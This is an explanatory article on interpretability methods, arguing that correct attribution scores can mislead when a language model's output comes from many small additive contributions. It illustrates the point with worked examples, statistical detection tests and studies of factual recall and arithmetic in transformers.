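# Why per-feature attribution fails when behaviour comes from many small additive contributions

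## What attribution scores are and what makes an effect diffuse

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model. If a classifier scores a scan for "tumour", for example, an attribution method gives each pixel a number for how much it contributed to that score. Researchers also apply the idea to neurons or larger components inside a model. In both cases, they usually then sort the numbers and study the largest, assuming that a few contributors account for most of the output.

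That assumption is wrong for some outputs. An output can be the sum of hundreds or thousands of contributions, each too small to stand out in any list.

### Features, baselines and logits

A feature here is any unit that receives an attribution score, which is a single number for that feature and one particular output. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that methods for scoring input features, such as the pixels of an image or the tokens (words and word fragments) of a text, use the same few techniques as methods for scoring a network's internal components. These techniques are perturbing the unit and recording how the output changes, taking the gradient of the output with respect to the unit, and fitting a simple linear model to the network's behaviour nearby.

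Every attribution score is relative to a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use f(x) − f(x′) for the quantity that most methods divide up, where x is the actual input and x′ is the baseline. Common baselines are all zeros, the average input, a random draw from the training data, or a blurred copy of the image. The choice of baseline affects the scores, so a black pixel contributes nothing against an all-black baseline but may contribute a good deal against a grey one.

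The function f usually returns a logit, the model's raw score for an output before conversion into a probability. With two possible outcomes, the conversion is the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^−z), so a logit z of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, +5 gives 0.9933 and −5 gives 0.0067. A language model produces a logit for every token in its vocabulary and converts them all together on the same principle.

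Ablation is the crudest kind of perturbation. The experimenter replaces a feature's value inside the running model and observes what changes. Oskin (2026) notes in *Through the Looking Glass* that a neural network has no natural "off" value, so the experimenter must choose a replacement. The three common choices are zero, the feature's mean over a sample of inputs, and its value on another input. When Oskin removed the highest-scoring components of a small language model, the effects of the three choices on the same predictions differed by at most seven percentage points.

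### A transformer's internal state is a running sum

Sums of many contributions are a natural concern in language models because nearly all of them are transformers, which build up their internal state by addition. At each token position, a transformer holds a vector called the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token. The stream then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and an MLP block, a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. Every head and MLP block computes a vector from the stream and adds it back. The stream at any depth is therefore the embedding plus a separate term from each earlier head and MLP block, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) set out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

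After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix to get the logits. Matrix multiplication preserves sums, so a token's logit is itself a sum, with one term for the embedding, one for each attention head and one for each MLP block. The only obstacle is a normalisation step just before the multiplication, which rescales the vector by its own size. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) handles this in the standard way, by holding the scale fixed at its value from the actual run so that the contributions add up exactly to the logit. Researchers call this direct logit attribution. Oskin applies it to single neurons and single channels of attention heads, which gives 46,080 terms in a twelve-layer model.

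The sum describes one run and is a poor guide to what would happen in a different one. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that each layer computes its term non-linearly from the stream that earlier layers produced, so changing an early term also changes the later ones. When Oskin removed the 4, 16 or 64 components with the largest contributions, the logit fell by only 42 to 50 percent of the sum of those contributions, because the outputs of the remaining components changed too.

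A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations, the intermediate values the model computes, as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and the reconstruction captured at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. The error term is the part of the activations that the reconstruction misses. More recent SAEs for smaller models can have far fewer features. The ones for Qwen3-1.7B that He, Wang and colleagues describe in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) have about 16,000 or 65,000 features, with a target of 80 or 160 active at once.

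A circuit is a small subgraph of a model's components that is responsible for a particular behaviour. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) finds circuits by scoring every component and keeping the top 1 to 30 percent. The models it studies have 234 to 1,188 components when these are attention heads and MLP blocks, and 229,376 to 350,208 when they are MLP neurons. Attribution graphs are related to circuits, but their nodes are sparse-autoencoder features. Both methods assume sparsity. The autoencoder's training penalises active features, and the circuit search discards components that score below the cutoff.

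### What makes an effect diffuse

Suppose the output of a model, on some input, has the form

output = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N

where b is the output at the baseline and cᵢ is the contribution of feature i. The effect is everything after b. It is a diffuse effect if each cᵢ is a small share of the total.

How small is a matter of degree, and the effective number of contributors puts a figure on it:

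N_eff = (|c₁| + … + |c_N|)² / (c₁² + … + c_N²)

Lopes (2012) studied this ratio in *Estimating Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing*, a paper on reconstructing signals from few measurements. Counting the nonzero entries is of little use there because hardly any entry in a real signal is exactly zero. The ratio lies between 1 and N. It equals the number of nonzero entries only if those entries all have the same magnitude, and it is close to k when k entries are large and the rest are small. The same ratio is also used to count effective dimensions, under the name "participation ratio". Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, report a participation ratio of 9.67 for people's answers to 15 survey questions, compared with 5.03 and 5.31 for the answers of two language models playing the same people.

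If a concentrated effect and a diffuse effect each total 10 over 1,000 features, the squared sum is 100 for both. In the concentrated effect, one feature contributes 9 and the other 999 share the remaining 1 equally. The sum of squares is about 81, so the effective number of contributors is 100 / 81 ≈ 1.23. In the diffuse effect, every feature contributes 0.01. The sum of squares is 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1, so the effective number is 100 / 0.1 = 1,000.

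Between these extremes, the effective number is harder to interpret. Suppose one feature contributes 5 and 999 others share another 5 equally. Half of the effect is spread very thinly, but the effective number is only about 4 because squaring gives so much weight to the one large term. *The Effective Number of Nonzeros* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places the ratio in a family of such counts, related to those used in ecology (the effective number of species) and finance (the effective number of assets in a portfolio). The paper favours a count based on the entropy of the shares, which gives 63 in this example. Its aim is to discount a long tail of small entries as noise. In attribution, that tail may be what one is looking for, so a low effective number does not rule out that a large part of the effect is diffuse. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) had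 already applied entropy to attribution scores to measure how complex an explanation is. By that measure, an explanation with equal scores for every feature is complex even if it is entirely faithful to the model.

The signs of the contributions are a second complication. The formula uses absolute values, so contributions against an output count as much as contributions for it, and in language models the two largely cancel. Reaching 90 percent of a typical prediction in Oskin's model takes 53 components if the target is the net total, but 23,971 if it is the sum of absolute values, even though the scores are the same. A claim that an output has "thousands of contributors" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which total was used. Contributors also differ in their importance to the final answer. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (2026), a small core of the network recovers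 the top of the output distribution, and the rest only refines it.

### The thousand-feature example

In a made-up model, the logit is −5 when every feature is at its baseline, which gives a probability of 0.0067. On one input, 1,000 features are active and each adds 0.01, which raises the logit by 10 to +5 and the probability to 0.9933. The features are separate, in that other inputs activate other subsets of them and each adds 0.01 regardless of which others are active. Nothing downstream recomputes when a feature is removed, so, unlike in a real transformer, a feature's contribution equals the effect on the logit of ablating it.

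The table shows the results of removing features in order of their scores, largest first. The last column is for the concentrated effect from above, where one feature contributes 9 of the 10.

| Features removed | Logit, diffuse | Probability, diffuse | Probability, concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | +5.00 | 0.9933 | 0.9933 |
| top 1 | +4.99 | 0.9932 | 0.0180 |
| top 20 | +4.80 | 0.9918 | 0.0177 |
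| 500 | 0.00 | 0.5000 | 0.0110 |
| all 1,000 | −5.00 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |

In the concentrated case, removing the first feature eliminates nearly all of the effect. In the diffuse case, all the scores tie, so the "top 20" could be any 20, and removing them changes the probability by 0.0015. An experimenter who stopped there would conclude that the features hardly matter, which is true of those 20 but not of all 1,000 together.

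The example is additive only in the logit. If we split the features into fifty groups of 20 and remove one group at a time, restoring each before removing the next, the drops in probability add up to about 0.07. Removing all the groups at once lowers the probability by 0.99. The logistic curve is nearly flat at +5, so the first few removals barely change the probability, whichever features we pick.

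### Interaction, redundancy and choice of basis

Small individual scores can have other causes, and a diffuse effect is easy to confuse with them.

One is interaction, the part of a joint effect that is not the sum of the separate effects. If two features each leave the output at 0 when present alone but together raise it to 10, all 10 units are interaction. In an additive pair, each feature would give 5 alone and the two would give 10 together. Most cases combine additive effects and interaction. Suppose y = x₁ × x₂, with both inputs at 1 in the baseline, and x₁ rises to 3 and x₂ to 5. The output rises by 14, from 1 to 15. Changing x₁ alone would have added 2, changing x₂ alone would have added 4, and the remaining 8 requires both changes. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an early paper on the attribution method DeepLIFT, divides such a joint term in half, which gives scores of 6 and 8. Shapley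 values, which average a feature's effect over all the sets of other features it could join, give the same scores here, but the even split is a convention. The logit in the thousand-feature example has no joint term, so it can be divided without one.

Redundancy also produces small effects, but it does so because several features can each produce the effect alone. If either of two features raises the output to 10, and both together also give 10, then removing one changes nothing. Removing one of the thousand diffuse features gives almost the same result. Keeping one feature and removing all the others distinguishes the two cases, because the output is still 10 with a redundant feature but only 0.01 with a diffuse one.

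Redundancy can also shrink the scores themselves. In an example from *Not Just a Black Box*, the output is the logistic function of x₁ + x₂. When x₁ is 100 and x₂ is 0, x₁ gets a score of 0.5. Raising x₂ to 100 as well cuts the score of x₁ to 0.25. *Not Just a Black Box* recommends scoring the sum before the logistic function, where x₁ gets 100 either way. These scores are additive again, but they no longer show that either feature would have been enough on its own. Real models also contain redundancy. Oskin searched for small sets of components that could produce a prediction with everything else at that position set to zero, and ran the search from two different starting points. Where both runs succeeded, the two sets shared no components about a fifth of the time.

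The hardest case to separate from a diffuse effect is a property that looks spread out because of the coordinates in use. If a model's state is the pair (5, 5) and its logit is the sum of the two numbers, each coordinate contributes 5. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees, so that one of them runs along the diagonal, doesn't change the model. But the state is now written as (7.07, 0) and the logit is 1.414 times the first number, so a single coordinate contributes all 10. The same can happen with 1,000 coordinates. If the state vector has length 10 and points in a direction that weights every coordinate equally, and the logit measures length along that direction, each coordinate contributes exactly 0.01, as in the thousand-feature example. Rotating the axes so that one of them runs along that direction reduces the effective number of contributors from 1,000 to 1.

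This could happen in the residual stream. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) explain in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that rotating the stream and adjusting the weight matrices to match leaves the model's function unchanged. A large feature should then put roughly 1/√d of its magnitude on each of the d coordinates. When they applied such a rotation to a trained model, the loss barely changed. However, the coordinates of trained models are not fully arbitrary. In a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates took extreme values, which they tentatively attribute to the optimiser used in training.

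Rotating the basis cannot by itself show whether an effect is diffuse, because any weighted sum becomes a single coordinate when an axis points along the weights. That depends on how the features vary across inputs. If the thousand coordinates always rise and fall together, one number describes them all, and it makes sense to treat them as one direction. If different inputs activate different subsets, as in the thousand-feature example, the new coordinate gives the total but doesn't show which features contributed to it.

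An attribution method might fail on the thousand-feature example by assigning some features the wrong score. It might also assign all thousand the correct score, 0.01, and still mislead a reader who looks only at the top 20, because those features account for just 2 percent of the effect.

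## Why correct scores can fail to explain a sum

The argument that correct scores can still mislead has four premises:

1. The output is the baseline output plus one contribution per feature, with no interaction.
2. For such a model, standard attribution methods give each feature a score equal to its contribution.
3. People read the largest scores, or test the scores one at a time, and treat the remaining features as irrelevant.
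4. When the effective number of contributors is large, those remaining features carry most of the effect.

If all four premises hold, the scores are correct and the mistake lies in how people use them. Additivity is assumed here, although real networks are only approximately additive. The other three premises need support.

### Additive models get correct scores

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, define two properties that together guarantee correct scores when the model is a sum of separate functions, f₁(x₁) + … + f_N(x_N). A method satisfies the completeness axiom if its scores always sum to the output minus the baseline output. It is linear if each feature in such a sum always gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. A model with one feature has only one score, so by the completeness axiom that score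 must equal the contribution cᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x′ᵢ), where x′ᵢ is the feature's baseline value.

Two of the most common methods, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, have both properties. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies that average by the feature's change from baseline. SHAP computes Shapley values. Ablating a feature and subtracting the new output from the original gives the same number. Bilodeau and colleagues note that most methods correctly identify a linear model, and their impossibility theorems concern richer models.

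Features inside a network are an exception. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, prove that integrated gradients can rank the branches of an exact sum in the wrong order when it scores internal activations. Suppose the input x moves from 0 to 1. One branch computes a = x² and adds a² to the output, so it contributes 1. Another adds 0.9x and contributes 0.9. Integrated gradients gives them 0.67 and 0.9 because it weights every step along the path equally, even though a changes slowly at first and quickly at the end. Conductance, a related method, weights each step by how much the activation changes, and gives 1 and 0.9. The two methods agree when each contribution is proportional to its activation, so both can give 0.01 for every feature in the thousand-feature example.

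### Truncation

When N features contribute equally, the top k account for k/N of the effect, so the top 20 in the thousand-feature example account for only 2 percent.

For unequal contributions, the effective number of contributors sets an upper limit. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the k largest absolute contributions sum to at most √k times the square root of the sum of all the squares. Dividing by the sum of all absolute contributions gives

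share of the top k ≤ √(k / N_eff)

With an effective number of 1,000, a list of 20 features can cover at most 14 percent of the total. A list needs at least N_eff/4 entries to cover half. The limit is exact, up to rounding, in the earlier case where one feature contributes half of the effect and the effective number is about 4. That case is arguably more misleading than the fully diffuse one, because a reader who finds one dominant feature has little reason to ask about the rest.

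Truncation is part of circuit discovery. Researchers keep only the top-scoring components or, as Wu and colleagues do, the top-scoring edges (connections between two components). Pruning an attribution graph is similar. People also truncate informally. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials by Liu and colleagues, who took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. In an additive model, that is roughly true of any one such criterion, but all of them together may still have an effect.

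Truncation is easy to fix by reporting the sum of the omitted scores alongside the top 20. In the thousand-feature example, that sum is 9.8.

### Detection

That repair works if the scores are exact. Ablating one feature on one input of a deterministic model gives an exact score, but scores become noisy when researchers average over a sample of inputs, use a gradient approximation to save computing time, or draw baselines at random. Suppose each of the thousand scores is the true contribution, 0.01, plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and a known standard deviation of 0.02.

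A score of 0.01 would not stand out, because some features that contribute nothing would score much higher. The probability that a standard normal error exceeds t is roughly e^(−t²/2), so among n such errors, the expected number above t drops to about one at t = √(2 ln n). For n = 1,000, t is 3.72, which puts the largest pure-noise score at about 3.72 × 0.02 ≈ 0.074. This is a slight overestimate, since the average maximum is nearer 0.065, but both figures are more than six times the true contribution. Noise also makes the signs unreliable. About 31 percent of the features get a negative score although every one of them raises the output, because an error only has to fall more than half a standard deviation below zero to outweigh a contribution of 0.01.

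Adding up the scores works much better. The true contributions sum to 10. Because the errors are independent, their variances add, so the standard deviation of the sum is 0.02 × √1,000 ≈ 0.63, and the sum is about 16 standard deviations from zero. Pooling N equal contributions improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √N.

If the contributions have unknown signs, they may cancel in the sum. Squaring the scores before adding them avoids this. Suppose each score is divided by 0.02, the standard deviation of its noise, and then squared. With no true contributions, the sum of the thousand squares follows a chi-square distribution with mean 1,000 and standard deviation √2,000 ≈ 44.7. A contribution of half a noise standard deviation, in either direction, adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the expected square, so a thousand of them add 250 to the expected total, which is 250 / 44.7 ≈ 5.6 of the total's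 standard deviations. The result shows that the features affect the output, but not whether they raise or lower it overall.

Counting the scores that pass a significance threshold can also reveal many small contributions. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, retell the statistician John Tukey's story of a young psychologist who is proud of 11 significant results from 250 tests at the 5 percent level, when chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey's "higher criticism" compares the number of significant results with the number expected by chance, and Donoho and Jin take the largest standardised excess over a range of significance levels. In the thousand-feature example, noise alone would put 50 scores above the 5 percent threshold of 0.033, and the true contributions raise the expected number to 126.

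| Quantity | Noise only (mean ± standard deviation) | Expected value in the example | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature's score | 0 ± 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Largest score | 0.065 ± 0.007 | 0.075 | 1.4 |
| Sum of squared scores, in noise units | 1,000 ± 45 | 1,250 | 5.6 |
| Number of scores above 0.033 | 50 ± 6.9 | 126 | 11 |
| Sum of scores | 0 ± 0.63 | 10 | 15.8 |

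The largest score has some use as a test. With the threshold at 0.078, where pure noise would cause a false alarm 5 percent of the time, it would detect something in about 30 percent of repetitions. But the feature it picked out would have a score about eight times its true contribution, and would matter no more than the other 999. More data would help. Averaging m independent measurements divides the noise by √m, so bringing the largest noise score down to 0.01 would take about 55 measurements of each feature, whereas the sum needs only one.

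These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If the errors of every pair of features had a correlation of 0.01, the sum would be only 4.8 standard deviations from zero, and with a correlation of 0.1 it would be 1.6. Correlated errors are a serious worry because any peculiarities of the inputs affect all the scores computed on them. The sum of squares is sensitive instead to the assumed noise level, and a researcher who overestimated the noise by 12 percent would miss the effect.

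### What statistics and genetics add

The best test depends on how many features contribute. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2010) studies a linear model with p features, only some of which have any effect. When more than about √p features have an effect, a sum-of-squares test is essentially optimal, provided the features are not too correlated. When fewer than about the fourth root of p do, testing the largest score is optimal. For p = 1,000, these thresholds are about 32 and 6 features, but the results are asymptotic, so the numbers are only a guide. The sum-of-squares test doesn't identify which features contribute.

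Donoho and Jin study cases with fewer than √p real effects among many nulls, where each effect is smaller than the largest noise value. They divide these cases into three regions. In one, the effects are too rare and weak for any test to detect. In another, they are strong enough to identify. In the region between, a test can establish that some effects are real, but nobody can say which. Higher criticism can detect the presence of effects in this middle region without prior information about their number or size. The basic theory assumes independent errors from a known normal distribution. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) describes extensions, including tests that require only that the noise be symmetric.

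Geneticists ran into the same problem with human height. A genome-wide association study tests hundreds of thousands of common DNA variants one at a time, using a very strict threshold because there are so many tests. By 2010 such studies had found about 50 variants for height, which together explained about 5 percent of the variance between people, although heritability was estimated at around 80 percent. Yang, Benyamin and colleagues (2010), in *Common SNPs explain a large proportion of heritability for human height*, fitted 294,831 variants at once in 3,925 unrelated people, rather than testing each one, and estimated that they jointly explained 45 percent (with a standard error of 8 points). Even the 180 genomic regions from a study of over 180,000 people explained only just over 10 percent, and no single variant explained more than 0.11 percent, according to *Quantitative Genetics in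 the Genomics Era*. Identifying most of the contributors took over a thousand times as many people as the joint estimate. Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues (2022), in *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, used data from 5.4 million people to identify 12,111 variants, which account for 40 percent of the variance in populations of European ancestry and 10 to 20 percent in others. Using whole genomes from 347,630 people, Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, estimated that variants jointly explain 71 percent of the variance in height, compared with 88 percent from comparisons of relatives. These are shares of variance across a population, so the parallel with contributions to a single output is loose.

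### How noisy circuit scores are

The noise level of 0.02 in the example is made up, but several groups have measured how much real circuit scores vary. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed exact scores for the edges of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, by replacing each edge's value with its value on an altered prompt. Across inputs for the same task, the standard deviation of an edge's score was often close to half its mean. With edge attribution patching, a fast gradient approximation, it often exceeded the mean. They also rebuilt the circuit on 100 resamples of the data for three models and three tasks. On average, two such circuits shared 56 percent of the edges found in either one. They tentatively suggest 80 percent as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

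The signs of the scores also change. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) scored edges on 10 samples of data from the same task. In GPT-2, 9.1 percent of edges had a positive score in some samples and a negative one in others on a task that requires choosing the right name to complete a sentence. In Qwen-2.5, 6.5 percent did on multiple-choice questions. Most of these edges probably have scores near zero, like the features in the example that get the wrong sign. Signs can also conflict within one edge's score. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) splits the scores by token position in five models and finds that 7 to 13 percent of the total absolute score cancels when the positions are added.

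Nikankin and colleagues tried discarding the unstable edges. The circuit then matched the full model less closely in four of six combinations of model and task, and more closely in the other two. In the worst case, the distance between circuit and model rose from 0.025 to 0.285. The discarded edges could have jointly carried an effect spread across many of them, but losing a few important edges with variable scores could produce the same result, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. When the aim was only to collect edges that improve performance on the task, the filter helped in all six combinations.

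Some of the variation reflects real differences in computation. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-2 small handles two groups of sentence templates in one grammar task with circuits that hardly overlap, so an average over templates mixes different computations. But replacing integrated gradients with conductance gave them circuits that were at least as stable, and often more stable, which suggests that part of the instability comes from the scoring method. The benefit of pooling depends on how independent the errors of different edges are, which remains unclear.

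### Description length

With enough data, a researcher can report exact scores for all thousand features, but a much shorter list would not be sufficient. The probability passes one half only when more than 500 of the features are present, and covering 90 percent of the effect takes 900. Specifying 20 of a sparse autoencoder's 65,000 features takes about 260 bits, while specifying 1,000 takes about 7,450 if they follow no pattern.

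One could reply that this list of scores is the explanation, because every entry is true, the entries add up to the effect, and in an additive model they predict what happens when any subset of the features is removed. If an output really has a thousand causes, any short account of it would be false.

The full list of scores is ideal for predicting the effects of removals, and a computer can easily handle its length. But if length didn't matter, a network's weights would already explain everything it does, because they determine every output exactly. People do interpretability research because they can't get what they want from the weights. For example, someone checking a tumour classifier wants to know whether it is responding to the tissue or to the make of scanner. A list of a thousand entries, each worth 0.1 percent of the effect, may contain the answer, but reading them one by one is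 a poor way to find it.

Whether a shorter account exists depends on what the contributors have in common. If all thousand features respond to the scanner, "scanner features, 10 units in total" is short and true. Height is partly like this. The variants that Yengo and colleagues identified cluster near genes known to cause disorders of skeletal growth, and researchers can detect the relevant biological pathways with smaller samples than they need for the individual variants. If the features have nothing in common, a short report can give the total and the effective number of contributors, but not their identities.

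## Diffuse effects measured in language models

The thousand-feature example is only an illustration, and real outputs could depend on a few large contributions. Several studies have counted the parts behind a language model's outputs, with results ranging from four to tens of thousands, partly because the studies use different tasks and count different things.

### How much of the network a prediction needs

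*Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* looks for the smallest part of a model that can reproduce the whole model's prediction. It tests ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, each on up to 5,000 Wikipedia passages averaging 40 words, so the results describe ordinary text rather than one hand-picked task.

The study represents a model as a graph. Each node is the state of one token's residual stream at one depth, and each edge adds a vector to a node. That vector is either the stream carried over from the previous node, the output of an MLP block, or what one attention head brings in from one token. Because every head has a separate edge for each token it can read from, attention accounts for over 99 percent of the edges. On a 100-token input, a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has 5,022,103 edges.

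An edge's score is the size of its vector (the sum of the absolute values of its entries) divided by the total size of all the vectors entering the same node. If three edges bring in vectors of size 6, 3 and 1, they score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A search starts from the final state of the last token and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node it has already reached, until it uses up a fixed budget. The researchers then set all the other edges to zero, run the model again, and compare its next-token probabilities with the original ones.

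| Share of edges kept | Edges on a 100-token input | What the subgraph recovers |
|---|---|---|
| under 0.01% | under 500 | very little |
| 0.1% | about 5,000 | the most likely token |
| 1% | about 50,000 | the top 40 to 60 percent of the probability mass |

Past 1 percent, progress slows sharply, and higher fidelity takes roughly ten times as many edges. Once a subgraph recovers the top 10 percent of the probability mass, each further 10 points multiplies the number of edges by a constant factor. The paper infers that this part of the prediction comes from the "additive accumulation" of relatively independent paths rather than from one densely interconnected component. Each batch of extra edges helps a little, whereas such a component would presumably do little until most of its edges were in place and then restore the output in a jump.

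The inference is reasonable but indirect. A sum of contributions can produce this kind of curve. If the largest contribution is 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, the first n add up to roughly the logarithm of n. But probabilities are not sums of contributions in the way that logits are, and the study doesn't test additivity directly, for example by removing two groups of edges separately and then together.

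If the contributions of five million edges shrank like this, the largest 20 would supply 22 percent of the total and the largest 5,000 would supply 57 percent. The effective number of contributors would be only about 156. A real prediction may therefore be closer to the earlier case of one large feature with a long tail than to a thousand equal features.

The scores can't settle this because they measure the size of a vector, not its effect on the output. A large vector may point in a direction that hardly changes the logits, or another edge may cancel it. A better search might also find a smaller subgraph that works as well, so 0.1 percent is an upper limit on the size needed. But the selected edges do matter. When the researchers zeroed only the selected attention and MLP edges, the prediction held up for the smallest selections but broke down for those larger than about 0.01 percent of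 the graph.

In an earlier preprint, *Sparse or Dense?*, the same group reached the opposite conclusion. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) analysed 13 models and described their computation as generally dense. The error fell roughly linearly as the subgraph grew, with no compact core. In OLMo2-7B, a subgraph with 30 percent of the edges recovered at most the top 20 percent of the probability mass.

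Both studies score edges by the size of their vectors and zero the low-scoring ones. The main difference is that the preprint applied a single cutoff to the whole model, while the later paper compares each edge only with others entering the same node. Vectors tend to grow longer in a transformer's later layers, so a single cutoff probably admits many late edges before the early ones. In the later paper, early and early-middle layers supply about 80 percent of the edges in the core. If the difference in cutoffs explains the gap between the two studies, a change in the scoring rule lowered the estimate for the most likely token from around 30 percent of the graph to 0.1 percent. Even 0.1 percent amounts to thousands of edges for a single token, which is diffuse by edge count, though the contributions are probably uneven.

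### Factual recall: four mechanisms that add up

The idea that language models add up separate contributions, none sufficient on its own, predates these measurements. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) studied how Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, completes prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They wrote 106 prompts covering ten relations, such as the country a landmark is in or the sport a person plays. They used direct logit attribution and also split each attention head's contribution by the tokens it came from.

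They found four kinds of contributor. Subject heads read from "Colosseum" and promote things associated with it, such as Italy and Rome. They do this regardless of the question, so a head that promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan does so even when the question is about his country. Relation heads read from "country" and promote many countries, without favouring the correct one. Mixed heads read from both words. The MLP blocks at the last token also promote many members of the right category. "Italy" becomes the top prediction because both the subject and the relation raise its score.

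Subject heads supplied 18 percent of the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24 percent, mixed heads 27 percent and MLP blocks 30 percent. These shares exclude several components that lowered that logit. Counting each mechanism as one contributor, the effective number of contributors is 3.9 out of a maximum of 4, so the contributions are well balanced but few.

Removing one mechanism usually raises the model's loss noticeably, meaning the model gives less probability to the right answer. Chughtai and colleagues cut only the mechanism's direct path to the logits, because other components tend to compensate when a component is removed entirely. The table gives the resulting increase in loss for four of the relations.

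| Relation | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLP blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plays the sport of | 17% | 254% | 346% | 483% |
| is in the country of | 250% | 710% | 375% | 207% |
| is a professor at | 128% | 503% | 79% | 714% |
| has the primary macronutrient of | 191% | 11% | 69% | 189% |

This effect is plural, not diffuse. Testing the mechanisms one at a time would reveal nearly all of them, and a list of four entries describes the whole sum. The same is true of a toy example in the paper, in which a model has to say whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the logit for "true" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The number 6 scores +0.5 and the number 4 scores −0.5. Neither circuit can do the task alone, but neither is hard to find, because removing either one makes the model wrong about 6.

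However, each of the four mechanisms is a group of components. The 30 percent from MLP blocks is the combined contribution of every MLP layer in the model, and Chughtai and colleagues didn't break it down by neuron. That part could well be diffuse at a finer scale.

Later work has complicated this division of labour. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) studies questions with several correct answers, where the model must name one and then avoid repeating it. Most attention heads contribute moderately to both promoting and suppressing answers, so it is hard to assign each head a single role. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compares model families. Blocking early MLP layers does the most damage in GPT and Llama models, while in Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model based on Qwen, blocking early attention layers also causes a large drop. Another test in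 the same paper, which severed selected attention layers, had suggested that attention hardly mattered in those models. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still splits recall by head and by source token. The general finding that several contributions add together still holds, but the four shares from Pythia-2.8b probably don't carry over to other models.

### Arithmetic: thousands of neurons with small effects

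Arithmetic comes much closer to the thousand-feature example. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how Llama3-8B answers prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced each neuron's activation with its value on a different prompt, and ranked the neurons by how much this shifted the probabilities of the two prompts' answers. For each of the four arithmetic operations, the top 200 neurons in each of 16 middle and late layers were enough to reproduce the correct answers with the other neurons in those layers fixed at their average activations. That is 3,200 neurons per operation, or about 1.5 percent of the neurons in those layers.

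The researchers matched 91 percent of these neurons to a simple rule, or heuristic. One neuron is active on subtraction problems with results between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond when an operand is even, or when the result has a certain digit in a certain place. Each neuron that applies to 226 − 68 raises the logit of 158 only slightly, but together they make 158 the model's answer. Nothing in this set of neurons corresponds to the column subtraction that children learn.

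To test this, Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy on the problems that the heuristic applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent. The model still got most of these problems right because other heuristics pushed towards the same answer. They also removed neurons separately for each problem, choosing those whose heuristics should apply to it. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. A single answer thus seems to depend on a few hundred neurons, and the set of neurons varies between problems.

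The model's mistakes also fit an additive explanation. In a comparison of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the incorrect ones had more applicable neurons on average, but those neurons' combined contribution to the right answer was slightly weaker. The sample and the difference are both small, but they suggest that the total contribution matters more than the number of contributors.

The paper doesn't report each neuron's share of the logit, so we can't calculate the effective number of contributors. The shares are unequal, since only a few neurons in each layer have a high effect when replaced alone. But the effect is diffuse by the definition used here, because hundreds of parts each add a little and no single part determines the answer. We can also describe the effect briefly, without listing 3,200 entries, by saying that the model combines rules about ranges, remainders and digits.

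Later estimates of the number of neurons involved have been both higher and lower. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for neurons whose activations distinguish between sums in one digit position, such as 7 + 1 in the units. In Llama3-8B, about 60 percent of the MLP neurons per layer qualified on addition problems, roughly 40 times the share that Nikankin and colleagues kept. The two figures measure different things, since a neuron's activation can carry information about a digit even if the neuron has almost no effect on the answer.

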